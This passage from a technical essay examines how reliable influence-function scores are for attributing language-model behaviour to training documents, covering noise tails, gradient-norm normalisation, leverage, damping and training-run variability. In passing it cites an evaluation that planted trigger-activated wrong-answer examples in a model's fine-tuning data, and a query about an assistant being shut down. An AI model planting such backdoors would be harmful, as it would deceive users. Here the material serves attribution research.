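The share of influence at the top gives a second benchmark. Under a bell curve, the scores above a cut-off $c$ have a total proportional to $e^{-c^2/2s^2}$. The top 1% of documents begins at 2.33$s$ and the positive scores begin at zero, so the top 1% holds this share of all positive influence:

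$$\frac{e^{-2.33^2/2}}{e^{0}} \approx 0.067$$

Grosse and colleagues found between 12% and 52%. Equal bell-curve noise therefore can't fully explain either statistic, though it could still account for most of the lower scores.

### Noise that varies between documents

Now suppose the documents still have no effect, but the noise is larger for some than for others. A convenient model gives each score a random sign and a log-normal size, meaning the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 1.4, a document one standard deviation above the median on this log scale has a score about four times the median size.

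Half of the scores are positive, so the top 1% of all documents is the top 2% of the positive ones, and it begins 2.05 standard deviations above the mean on the log scale. Weighting each document by its score shifts the bell curve up by $\sigma$ standard deviations. The top 1%'s share of the total positive score is therefore the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds 2.05 − $\sigma$. This is 12% when $\sigma$ is about 0.9 and 52% when $\sigma$ is about 2.1, so noise alone can produce the whole range that Grosse and colleagues found.

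The same model can match the slopes. Under this model, the highest of 2.5 million positive scores is about 5.05 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, and the 500th is about 3.54 above it. With $\sigma$ at 1.4, the top score is $e^{1.4 \times 1.51}$, or about 8.3, times the 500th, which gives a slope of −0.34. Drawing each error from a normal distribution whose standard deviation varies log-normally gives nearly the same slope.

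| Scores with no real effect behind them | Slope over the top 500 | Positive influence in the top 1% of all documents | Positive influence in the top 5% of positive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bell-curve noise | −0.06 | 7% | 15% |
| Exponential noise | −0.10 | 10% | 20% |
| Log-normal, $\sigma$ = 0.9 | −0.22 | 12% | 23% |
| Log-normal, $\sigma$ = 1.4 | −0.34 | 26% | 40% |
| Log-normal, $\sigma$ = 2.1 | −0.50 | 52% | 68% |

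Exponential noise, in which the number of scores above a given size falls by a constant factor for each equal step up, has a lighter tail than any log-normal. Under this noise, the top fraction $q$ of documents with positive scores holds $q(1 - \ln q)$ of the positive influence. For the top 5%, that is 0.05 × 4.0, or 20%. Ruis and colleagues give the same figure as an example of top documents holding a disproportionate share of influence. It is only 5 percentage points more than the 15% that bell-curve noise with the same spread for every document would put there.

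The slope and the share depend on different parts of the distribution, so a noise model can match one and miss the other. Suppose one document in a hundred has noise ten times as large as the rest, with bell-curve noise in both groups. The top 1% then holds about 13% of the positive influence, which is inside the reported range, but the slope is only about −0.10, which doesn't match the reported slopes. To match those too, the size of the noise has to vary across documents over a wide and fairly continuous range.

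Matching both statistics from Ruis and colleagues is harder still. The log-normal that fits their slopes puts about 40% of positive influence in the top 5%, twice the share in their example. If that example is typical, most of the scores are spread fairly evenly and only the extreme top is steep. Real effects or very large errors in a small number of documents could each cause this pattern.

The log-normal model also requires errors to vary widely in size. With $\sigma$ at 1.4, the 500th-largest score is about 140 times the median size, and the top score is more than a thousand times the median. Testing whether errors really vary that much requires evidence other than the tail itself.

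Some sets of influence scores show no obvious heavy tail. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) rescaled the scores for five validation examples per task to a standard spread and found that almost all the distributions looked close to a bell curve. But comparing whole distributions could easily miss a heavy tail that contains only one document in ten thousand.

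### Why errors grow with the gradient

The influence formula gives a good reason to expect unequal noise. Let $v$ be the correct query gradient after multiplication by the inverse curvature, and let $\hat v$ be the approximation that a study uses. The score is $\hat v^{\top} g_d / N$, so the approximation contributes an error of

$$\frac{(\hat v - v)^{\top} g_d}{N} = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert \hat v - v \rVert \;\lVert g_d \rVert \,\cos\theta_d$$

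where $\theta_d$ is the angle between the approximation error and the document's gradient. The length $\lVert \hat v - v \rVert$ is the same for every document. If the approximation error points in a direction unrelated to the documents, the cosine behaves like a draw from a narrow bell curve that is also the same for every document. Only the gradient norm, $\lVert g_d \rVert$, differs. A document whose gradient is a hundred times as long as another's will typically have an error a hundred times as large.

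The error from linear extrapolation may grow even faster, because the first omitted term grows with the square of the parameter shift. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* on a simple image classifier for which they could compute exact answers. The more extra weight they gave a training example, the less the ranking from the linear approximation agreed with the exact ranking.

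Li and colleagues also split the document gradient into two parts: how the model's outputs respond to its parameters, and how the training loss responds to those outputs. For a language model, the second part is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the next token and large when it predicts badly. Garbled, mislabelled or otherwise surprising text therefore tends to have a large gradient. Document length also affects the gradient's size, because the gradient is usually a sum over tokens. But Ruis and colleagues cut every document to 512 tokens, so differences in length can't explain the tails they found.

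If long gradients dominate the scores, the same documents should rank highest for unrelated queries. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) found this pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits. Across 10,000 test images, only 2,704 different training examples ranked as the most influential. The model gave the correct labels of those examples an average probability of just 0.17, so it still misclassified most of them. In one illustration, a single poorly fitted image ranked first for every test image shown. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports more generally that abnormal or wrongly predicted training examples often appear highly influential for every test example.

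The problem also occurs in language models. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) reported that plain influence functions frequently ranked outliers with large gradient norms first. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024), searches that did not correct for gradient norms often returned long, irrelevant passages.

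The curvature correction also affects which documents reach the top. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with a plain product of gradients, which omits curvature, on 100,000 passages and their smallest model. For a query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 passages contained relevant keywords, compared with 10 of the plain product's. The plain product's top-ranked passage was a glossary of used-car damage reports for that query and a transcript of a craft tutorial for the query about shutting down an assistant. EK-FAC is also an approximation, so its rankings may contain a milder form of the same error.

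### Dividing out the gradient norm

Several methods correct for gradient norm. Barshan and colleagues proposed RelatIF, which looks for the training example that would change the query most for a fixed amount of change to the model as a whole. One version divides the usual score by the square root of the document's influence on itself:

$$\frac{g_{\text{query}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_d}{\sqrt{g_d^{\top} H^{-1} g_d}}$$

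Doubling the document's gradient doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the gradient's length cancels. Choe and colleagues used this version in LoGra, their method for compressing gradients so that they could score a billion tokens of text for models with up to 8 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues' TrackStar rescales every corrected gradient to length 1, so its scores lie between −1 and 1. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), Hammoudeh and Lowd similarly rescaled each gradient in an existing method to length 1.

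Normalised rankings usually look more sensible. On the digit classifier, RelatIF returned more than 8,500 different top examples for the 10,000 test images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of about 0.93. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) compared both kinds of score for a handwritten 5 in a dataset with deliberately corrupted labels. The top three examples were 5s in a similar style when scores were normalised, but without normalisation an image mislabelled as a 5 could rank highly because its gradient was so large.

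But a sensible-looking list isn't necessarily more accurate. A large gradient moves the parameters further during training, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* stresses that gradient size significantly affects what a model learns. Dividing out gradient size could remove real influence along with the noise.

Barshan and colleagues have the most direct evidence for this objection. For each of 100 test images, they removed the top-ranked training example and retrained the classifier. Removing the example chosen by plain influence functions moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing RelatIF's choice, and changed the losses on the training set by more than ten times as much. It also changed the test image's own loss slightly more, by 0.0106 on average, against 0.0084 and 0.0086 for the two versions of RelatIF. That difference is about the size of the standard errors,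 so the two methods may be equally good at finding the examples that matter for one image. Still, the examples with large gradients weren't false positives, because removing them affected nearly everything the model did.

Chang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a language model with 8 billion parameters. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. For each of 5,415 facts, they averaged this change over the top ten passages from a corpus of 365 million. The average increase was 0.04% when passages were ranked by unnormalised scores, 1.95% with normalised gradients, and 2.11% with the full TrackStar method.

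This is strong evidence that the longest gradients in that ranking carried mostly noise. The test set no limit on how much a passage could change the rest of the model, so a passage with a large effect on everything should have done well. Chang and colleagues reasoned similarly and concluded that normalisation removes noise. However, they used the optimiser Adafactor, which in its standard form caps the size of each update. If the cap applied, it would have weakened the effect of the passages with the longest gradients. Taking one step on a passage at the end of training also differs from having it in the corpus from the start.

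The two results can both be right. The digit classifier was a simple model for which influence functions work well, so a long gradient mainly magnified a real effect. In a large language model, the approximations are much rougher, and a long gradient also magnifies their errors. The second case seems the better guide to the published language-model rankings, but it doesn't show how much of any particular high score is error.

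Normalisation doesn't remove every odd result either. TrackStar ranked a page about a comics podcast first for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit. When the model wrongly answered that the language of "Présent" was English, one of TrackStar's top three passages repeated a notice that an entry was only available in English and other languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that many slightly relevant repetitions can add up to a high score. The eclipse page that Ruis and colleagues found also repeats its title several times, which would fit that explanation.

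Normalised and plain scores also measure different things. Li and colleagues distinguish errors in estimating an effect from differences in which effect a method is meant to estimate. On their image classifier, even with exact calculations, the effect of one extra training step on an example was almost uncorrelated with the effect of giving that example slightly more weight and training to the end. A RelatIF score estimates a document's influence relative to its overall effect on the model, rather than a change in log-probability, so adding up such scores doesn't show what share of an output the top documents account for.

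### The heavier tail wins

If a score's true effect and its error are independent, and at least one of them has a power-law tail, then for large values of $x$

$$P(\text{score} > x) \approx P(\text{effect} > x) + P(\text{error} > x)$$

An extreme score usually has only one extreme part, either real influence or noise, because two large values rarely coincide. Far enough into the tail, nearly all scores are large because of the part with the heavier tail, and they share that part's tail exponent.

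For example, suppose that in a scan of five million documents, 500 have true effects above 1, and the number above a higher cut-off is inversely proportional to the cube of that cut-off. Only 50 have errors above 1, but the number of errors above a higher cut-off is inversely proportional to its square, so the errors have the heavier tail.

| Cut-off | Expected number with a true effect above it | Expected number with an error above it | Share due to true effects |
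|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 2 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 83% |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

Here the top of the ranking is its least reliable part. With bell-curve noise, the top was the most reliable, so stricter cut-offs gave better lists. Checking only the highest-scoring documents would make the ranking as a whole look too unreliable here and too reliable with bell-curve noise.

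A heavy tail in the scores thus shows that either the effects or the errors have a heavy tail, but it doesn't show which. Heavy-tailed errors can hide real effects whose tail is lighter. If the effects have the heavy tail instead, bell-curve errors may still outweigh them in the millions of ordinary scores without noticeably changing the highest ones.

The rule assumes that effects and errors are independent, and gradient norms make that doubtful. Suppose a document's norm $w$ multiplies both its effect and its error, so the effect is $wa$ and the error is $wb$, where $a$ and $b$ follow bell curves and don't depend on $w$. A wide spread of norms then gives both the effects and the errors a heavy tail. But the norm cancels out of the ratio between them, so the reliability rule still applies, and the expected effect is the same fraction of every score, however high.

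When the noise was the same size in every score, a power law extending far above the noise had almost no inflation at its top. If the norm scales both the true effect and the noise, and the two contribute equally, every score, including the highest, is on average twice the true effect. Both cases can produce the same observed tail, despite their different amounts of inflation.

### What a power-law fit adds

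Grosse and colleagues tested their power laws by measuring the largest gap between the observed distribution and the fitted one. They rejected a fit when a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. But a test on 500 points has little power to tell a power law from a log-normal.

The top 500 of 2.5 million log-normal sizes follow a slightly curved line on a log-log plot. The largest gap between their cumulative distribution and the best-fitting power law is only about 0.013, whatever the value of $\sigma$. With 500 points, random variation typically produces a gap of about 0.03, and the test would reject the power law only if the gap reached about 0.043, so it would accept most log-normal tails as power laws. The two clear rejections among the eight queries are therefore more informative than the other results. Both had p-values of 0.01, which should rarely happen twice in eight tests if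 every tail followed a power law.

The scores that Ruis and colleagues fitted also typically span less than a factor of ten, and many smooth curves look nearly straight over such a narrow range.

The fitted exponent can depend on how many points a researcher keeps. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, 2026) found this in data on how many connections each member of a network has. In one network of physics co-authors, an automatic method kept the 58 best-connected people and estimated an exponent of 6.05. When Wang required the method to keep between 162 and 646 people, it kept 579 and the estimate fell to 3.02.

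Log-normal noise would cause a similar shift in influence scores. With $\sigma$ at 1.4, fitting a power law to the top 500 of five million scores gives an exponent of about 2.9 for the share of scores above $x$, while fitting one to the top 50,000 gives about 1.9. The first exponent correctly implies that the noise has a finite standard deviation, but the second implies an infinite one.

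## How closely do influence functions match the effect of removing a document?

Influence functions can predict the effect of removing a training example almost perfectly in small, regularised models. In deep networks, their predictions often match the results of retraining poorly, and the errors can make a document's score too small or too large.

### The fragility debate

Koh and Liang showed in 2017 that influence functions agreed well with retraining for an image classifier with 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether this held for other networks. They began with networks small enough that they could compute the curvature matrix exactly, trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers. They chose the test flower with the highest loss and removed influential training flowers one at a time. After each removal, they continued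 training from the finished network and compared the actual change in the test flower's loss with the predicted change.

The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

They then moved to larger image classifiers and removed the 40 training images with the highest scores for a given test image. These are the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, using weight decay:

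| Network, from shallow to deep | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Correlation within the top 40 is a demanding test because it leaves out the easy comparisons between top-scoring and ordinary examples. It is also the relevant test for someone who reads only the top of the list.

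On the photographs, influence estimates for VGG13 agreed with retraining better without weight decay (0.73) than with it. For the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But Basu and colleagues doubted their own reference values for this dataset. When they trained the original network for two more passes through the full dataset, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Removing one photograph would probably have a far smaller effect, so the extra training could easily hide it.

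Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the validation procedure was partly at fault. They repeated each Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. Their procedure differed from the earlier one because they removed the training flowers with the highest loss, but the result suggests that the earlier trends on Iris may have been due to chance.

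They also objected to rank correlation as a measure. In one of their examples, a digit classifier had a rank correlation of about 0.85 even though the predicted and actual changes in loss clearly differed. They objected to retraining from the finished network as well. On the digits, the test loss jumped sharply during this retraining, which suggests that the network had left the solution at which they had computed the scores.

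Epifano and colleagues' own results for larger networks were still poor, with agreement falling sharply as the number of parameters grew. They concluded that flawed validation leaves no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. That conclusion is too generous, because the same flaws leave little evidence that influence functions are accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice, and presents an alternative that aims to estimate a different quantity.

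### Holding the network near its solution

That alternative comes from Bae and colleagues, whose five sources of mismatch lead step by step from full retraining to an influence function:

1. Start from the finished network instead of from random parameters.
2. Penalise movement away from the finished parameters, which is what damping does.
3. Replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the network's existing predictions.
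4. Replace the network's curved response with a straight line.
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately.

The first three steps define the proximal Bregman response, the change in a trained network that is held near its current solution while one example loses its weight. If $\theta^s$ stands for the finished parameters and $L_d$ for the loss on document $d$, the new parameters are

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{N} L_d(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

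The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved from the finished network's prediction. The middle term favours a higher loss on $d$, which imitates removing it, and the last term keeps the parameters close to where they were. The divergence also solves the problem that Basu and colleagues met on ImageNet, where a network that stopped training early would keep improving if training resumed, whichever example was missing. With the divergence, the finished network is already the best solution until $d$ is down-weighted.

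In tests on image, regression and language models, the first three steps caused most of the mismatch with retraining. For most networks, the errors from the last two steps were at least ten times smaller. In a two-layer language model trained for ten passes through its data, the biggest gap came from stopping training before convergence, which is also usual for large language models.

On the MNIST digits, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training images, one at a time, and correlated the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of reference:

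| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished network | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation beyond ±0.23 about a third of the time, so most individual figures in the two retraining columns mean little. The contrast with the last column is still clear. Influence functions ordered the removals less accurately than these figures suggest, since LeNet's rank correlation with the proximal Bregman response was only 0.52.

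*Steering by Influence* (2026) adopts this target in later work, describing the damped formula as the exact influence on the proximal Bregman response. This holds for a very small change in a document's weight, with curvature computed by the Gauss-Newton method, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. Estimating the effect of removing the document entirely still requires extrapolating from that small change, and a large model also requires approximating the curvature with a method such as EK-FAC.

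The proximal Bregman response is a good substitute for the leave-one-out effect when the question is how a finished model would react to a small push away from one document. Explaining where a behaviour came from also requires knowing what would have happened earlier in training. For example, an early document might help a model acquire a skill that later documents build on. Removing that document's weight at the end of training, while holding all other predictions in place, may hardly affect the skill. Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss changes of this kind, such as the formation of complex circuits, and they did not test how well the proximal Bregman response captures training.

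### What tests on 500 documents can validate

Grosse and colleagues tested whether EK-FAC matches the proximal Bregman response. On small regression and image datasets, they computed scores for 500 random training examples and correlated them with the response, averaging over ten repetitions. They ran a similar test on a language model with 810 million parameters, using five queries that included the one about shutdown. EK-FAC agreed with the response better than a plain product of gradients, and about as well as a much slower iterative solver.

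These results support using EK-FAC as a less compute-intensive replacement for the solver, but they provide much less evidence about the highest scores. The power laws describe only the top 1 in 10,000 passages, and about 19 in 20 random samples of 500 would contain none of these.

Correlation also ignores scale, because tripling every score leaves it unchanged. But the argument that many passages contribute to an output depends on the absolute size of the scores. And the power laws came from a model with 52 billion parameters, more than 60 times as large as the language model in this test.

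### Leverage makes some scores too small

Selection inflates the highest scores, but influence functions also have an error that shrinks them. Suppose a model estimates a number by averaging two observations, 0 and 10. The estimate is 5, and removing the 10 lowers it to 0. The influence function predicts a fall of only 2.5, half the true change.

The prediction is too small because removing an observation also removes the curvature it supplied. In linear regression, let $x_i$ be the features of example $i$, $r_i$ its residual (the gap between the observed and fitted values), and $H = \sum_j x_j x_j^{\top}$ the curvature. The influence function estimates the size and direction of the parameter change as $H^{-1}x_i r_i$. Exact removal uses the curvature of the remaining data, and a standard identity for inverting matrices gives

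$$(H - x_i x_i^{\top})^{-1} x_i r_i = \frac{H^{-1} x_i r_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^{\top} H^{-1} x_i$$

The quantity $h_i$ is the example's leverage, which ranges from 0 to 1. The exact effect of removing the example is the influence-function value divided by $1-h_i$. The influence function therefore gives half the exact effect for an example with leverage 0.5, as in the average above, and a tenth of it for one with leverage 0.9.

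A training example has high leverage when few other examples constrain the same parameters. If the same holds in language models, the only document that states an obscure fact would have high leverage, and influence functions would understate the effect of removing it. They would therefore understate how concentrated influence is in one of the clearest cases where it really does come mainly from a single document.

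*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) corrects for leverage, $h_i$, by dividing each example's influence by $1-h_i$. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on logistic regression, a simple classifier, using datasets of images, emails and sounds. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from each dataset and refitted the model. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the resulting changes, while the rescaled estimates were close to the true values in almost every case.

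The size of the underestimate depended on how much data the model had for each parameter. The average leverage can't exceed the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, which is about 0.01 for a dataset of 40,000 film reviews with 512 features. Rubinstein and Hopkins found little difference between the two methods when examples greatly outnumbered features. When they cut the number of reviews, the ordinary estimates became less accurate. On a dataset of dog and fish pictures with more features (2,048) than images (1,800), the ordinary method was accurate only with strong regularisation.

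Removing a group of documents can make the underestimate much worse. If a corpus contains 20 identical passages with a leverage of 0.045 each, removing one has an effect only about 5% larger than its score. The 20 passages have a combined leverage of 0.9, so in linear regression the true effect of removing them all is ten times the sum of their scores. Rescaling each passage's score separately would correct almost none of this gap. The accuracy guarantee for the rescaled method therefore assumes that different examples have little overlap.

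*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) studied groups of training examples. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence as showing that predictions for groups can have a high rank correlation with the true effects and still have large absolute errors. So a ranking of groups can be useful even when the predicted effects are much too small.

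In principle, leverage can offset the winner's curse. If half of a top score is noise on average, shrinkage halves the score to give its expected value. If the document's leverage is 0.5, correcting for leverage then doubles that value, which restores the original score. The two errors cancel in this example but need not cancel in general, and a document selected purely because of error has no real effect for the score to underestimate.

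### Damping and curvature

Damping can shrink scores much further. In the earlier toy model, the two parameters have curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and both gradients are (1, 1). Without damping, the score was 10.1 before the division by $N$. Grosse and colleagues set damping to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, which would be about 0.5 here. The score then becomes 1/10.5 + 1/0.6, or about 1.8.

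In this toy model, how far the top document scores above another also depends heavily on damping. A second document with gradient (1, 0) would score 0.1 without damping and slightly less with it. Damping reduces the first document's score from 101 times the second's to about 18.5 times.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) considers random variations of the trained model and restricts how far they move from the original. To a first approximation, this method gives the damped influence function, and the damping constant is the strength of the restriction. Bae and colleagues found that more damping made influence functions more accurate for the proximal Bregman response but moved that response further from the result of retraining.

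In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how well influence scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled this measure. The best settings differed between datasets and models, so a damping value that worked on one model may fail on another.

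But *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) found that low-curvature directions, which damping suppresses most, are essential for good estimates. It also notes that stopping an iterative solver early has a similar effect to damping. These findings are compatible if the low-curvature directions contain both real influence and large errors. Damping would then need to be strong enough to keep the errors from dominating but weak enough to preserve the influence.

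Better estimates of curvature should ease this trade-off. Hong and colleagues compared approximations of the curvature in small networks trained on 1,617 tiny images of digits, and the more accurate approximations consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the loss in quality came from K-FAC, the simpler method that EK-FAC builds on, because it misestimates how much curvature there is along each direction. EK-FAC corrects those amounts but not the directions, so it removes only part of the error. The same comparison isn't possible for a large language model.

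### Asking about a different behaviour

Scores and retraining sometimes disagree because they measure different things. In exact calculations by Li and colleagues, the rankings changed when the researchers measured a classifier's raw score for the right answer instead of its loss. The rankings could also differ between removing an example and giving it extra weight.

They then examined how much this choice matters in an 8-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it on science questions, including planted examples that taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. They scored each ranking by how well it put the planted examples first. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random order scored 0.105.

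TracIn adds up gradient products from several points in training. It scored 0.104 when it targeted the model's loss on the explanation, 0.48 for the loss on the whole response, and 0.87 for the raw score of the answer token. The model, data and method were the same in all three cases.

No target was best in every case. In a separate test with mislabelled photographs, switching from loss to the raw score for the correct label raised TracIn's result from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered an influence-function method's result from 0.54 to 0.42.

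The same problem could affect the shutdown query, because only some words of the assistant's reply express the refusal. A score for the whole reply also counts documents that influenced only the other words.

### Are the errors larger for high-scoring documents?

In one direct comparison on the small convolutional network, Basu and colleagues removed, for each test image, the 100 training images with the highest scores and 100 from around the 30th percentile. With weight decay, the scores agreed well with retraining for the top group and much less well for the other. They concluded that only the top scores were precise.

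The comparison doesn't establish that, because correlation depends on the spread of the true effects as well as on the size of the errors. Suppose the errors have standard deviation $e$ in both groups, while the true effects have standard deviation 3$e$ in the top group and 0.3$e$ in the 30th-percentile group. The correlations would then be 0.95 and 0.29. Doubling the top group's errors would lower its correlation only to 0.83. The 30th-percentile images did have less varied scores, so a smaller spread of true effects could explain much of the difference in correlation. The network was also trained on only about 6,000 images, so the top 100 were nearly 2% of the data, compared with 0.01% in the language-model fits.

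There are theoretical reasons to expect larger errors in the highest scores. Long gradients and selection both contribute, as does leverage, which tends to be higher for these documents. In linear regression, an example's score for a given query can't exceed a fixed multiple of $|r_i|\sqrt{h_i}$, so a very high score requires a large residual, high leverage or both. High leverage makes the score underestimate the effect of removing the example, whereas selection favors overestimates.

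We can't tell from the existing tests which effect is larger in a large language model, because Bae et al. and Grosse et al. checked random examples, and Rubinstein and Hopkins worked with logistic regression. Correcting only for the winner's curse could therefore shrink a score that was already too small.

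## How much of a score depends on the luck of one training run?

In small image classifiers, random differences between training runs often change a prediction more than removing one training image does. Nobody has measured this for the documents ranked most influential in a large language model. But researchers who trained hundreds of smaller language models found some documents whose effects were much too large and consistent to be due to chance.

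### Removing one image at a time

Nguyen and colleagues measured the leave-one-out effect for every pair of training and test images in two small datasets. One had 150 training and 900 test images of handwritten digits from MNIST (135,000 pairs), and the other had 500 training and 500 test photographs from CIFAR-10 (250,000 pairs). They trained a small network ten times on the full training set and kept five checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the end of each run. They repeated this with each training image left out in turn, so every comparison involved 50 checkpoints trained with an image and 50 trained without it.

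For each pair, a statistical test compared the average change in the test image's loss with the variation between models. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if removing the image had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same test on influence scores. These are the mean p-values over all pairs:

| What varied between runs | Digits, true effect | Digits, influence function | Photographs, true effect | Photographs, influence function |
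|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting values | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.692 | 0.575 |
| Only the order of the data | 0.025 | under 0.001 | 0.487 | 0.484 |

When the starting values varied, the scores and the effects they estimate were about equally noisy. The noise also grew with model complexity. When only the data order varied, the mean for true effects on the digits rose from 0.025 in the small network to 0.786 in a vision transformer, a more complex image model.

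These averages are only a rough guide to the noise. If no image had any effect, the p-values from a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5, so 0.692 is suspiciously high. A likely cause is that the runs with and without an image began from the same starting values and so shared some of their random variation, while the test's variance also included differences between starting values. The published formula also contains an error that pushes the p-values down. It divides the variance by 2,500, the number of ways to pair 50 models with 50 others, as if each pair were independent evidence. Dividing by 50 would make the standard error about seven times as large.

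The same 50 full-data models were the baseline for every removed image. If they happened to predict a test image unusually well, removing any training image would have seemed to hurt that prediction. This may partly explain why nearly every pair of digits looked significant when only the data order varied.

A few pairs with very strong effects would also barely change the mean p-value. If one pair in 10,000 had an effect so strong that its p-value was zero, the mean would fall by less than 0.0001. Nguyen and colleagues found pairs with little noise in every experiment on convolutional networks, but practically none with the transformer. They recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. However, a well-calibrated test with a threshold of 0.05 would pass about 6,750 of the 135,000 digit pairs even if none had a real effect, and anyone who keeps only the significant pairs will overestimate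 their effects.

The datasets were also tiny. Each digit made up 1/150 of the training set, whereas a passage in a language model's corpus is one of many millions. When the researchers trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits, the mean p-value for true effects was 0.761 across a sample of 1,000 pairs. A single example's effect was hard to detect at that size, but language models can memorise a rare text, which a digit classifier has little reason to do.

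### Is the score wrong, or the check?

None of the methods Nguyen and colleagues tested had average scores that tracked the average leave-one-out effects. Agreement was better among the low-noise pairs but still weak. Averages over ten runs may themselves be too noisy to serve as a reference, so the poor agreement doesn't necessarily mean the methods are flawed.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network on a dataset about concrete, removed examples one at a time, and compared the retrained networks' outputs with predictions from a method that follows each example's effect through training. The correlation was close to zero in single runs, but it rose as they averaged over more runs for each removed example, approaching 0.9 with hundreds of runs. Noise in individual runs had hidden how good the predictions were. Some of the poor agreement in the fragility debate may have the same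 cause.

That result shows that a weak correlation with a few retrained models is poor evidence against a method. But it came from a very small network and a method that takes more compute than influence functions, so it doesn't show that influence functions would do as well in a language model.

A stable score isn't necessarily a good one. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the cosine of the angle between the training and test gradients, which ignores the gradients' lengths. With random starting values, its mean p-value on the digits was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the true effects. They called the score overconfident because it barely changed between runs, even though the effect it was meant to estimate did change.

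### Influence as a hypothesis test

*f-INE* builds the noise into the definition of influence. The paper's first experiment trained a small network on digits in two data orders that differed only in which of two images came first. The conference poster for *f-INE* gives the scores of one of those images, along with each method's consistency over many random seeds:

| Method | Score in first order | Score in second order | Consistency over seeds |
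|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 8.65 | 3.42 | 0.567 |
| TracIn | 9.86 | 3.87 | 0.564 |
| TRAK | 6.04 | 3.52 | 0.736 |
| f-INE | 2.76 | 2.44 | 0.938 |

TRAK compresses gradients and combines several trained models, which may be why it was steadier than the first two. To measure consistency, the researchers selected a set of examples in each run, then divided the number of examples in both runs' sets by the number in at least one. For sets of equal size, a result of 0.567 means that the two sets shared about 72% of their examples.

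The paper illustrates why an average effect may not be enough. Suppose removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same. Someone who retrains once will probably notice only the first effect, but someone who trains many models and keeps the best will gain more by removing the second example.

*f-INE* therefore asks how easily one could tell, from a model's behaviour, whether its training data included the example. If training with and without it produces two distributions of models, any test for telling them apart has a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$. When both distributions are bell curves of equal width, a single number describes the whole trade-off between the two errors:

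$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a test would detect the example's presence 26% of the time if $\mu$ is 1 and 91% of the time if $\mu$ is 3. According to the paper, bell curves are a reasonable assumption because training combines very many small steps.

Under that assumption, $\mu$ is the example's average effect divided by the run noise. A document with an effect of 0.01 and noise of 0.001 has a $\mu$ of 10, while one with an effect of 0.1 and noise of 0.1 has a $\mu$ of 1. Ranking by $\mu$ therefore favours effects that are easy to detect, which may not be large. Adding up $\mu$ across the top documents also wouldn't show what share of an output they account for.

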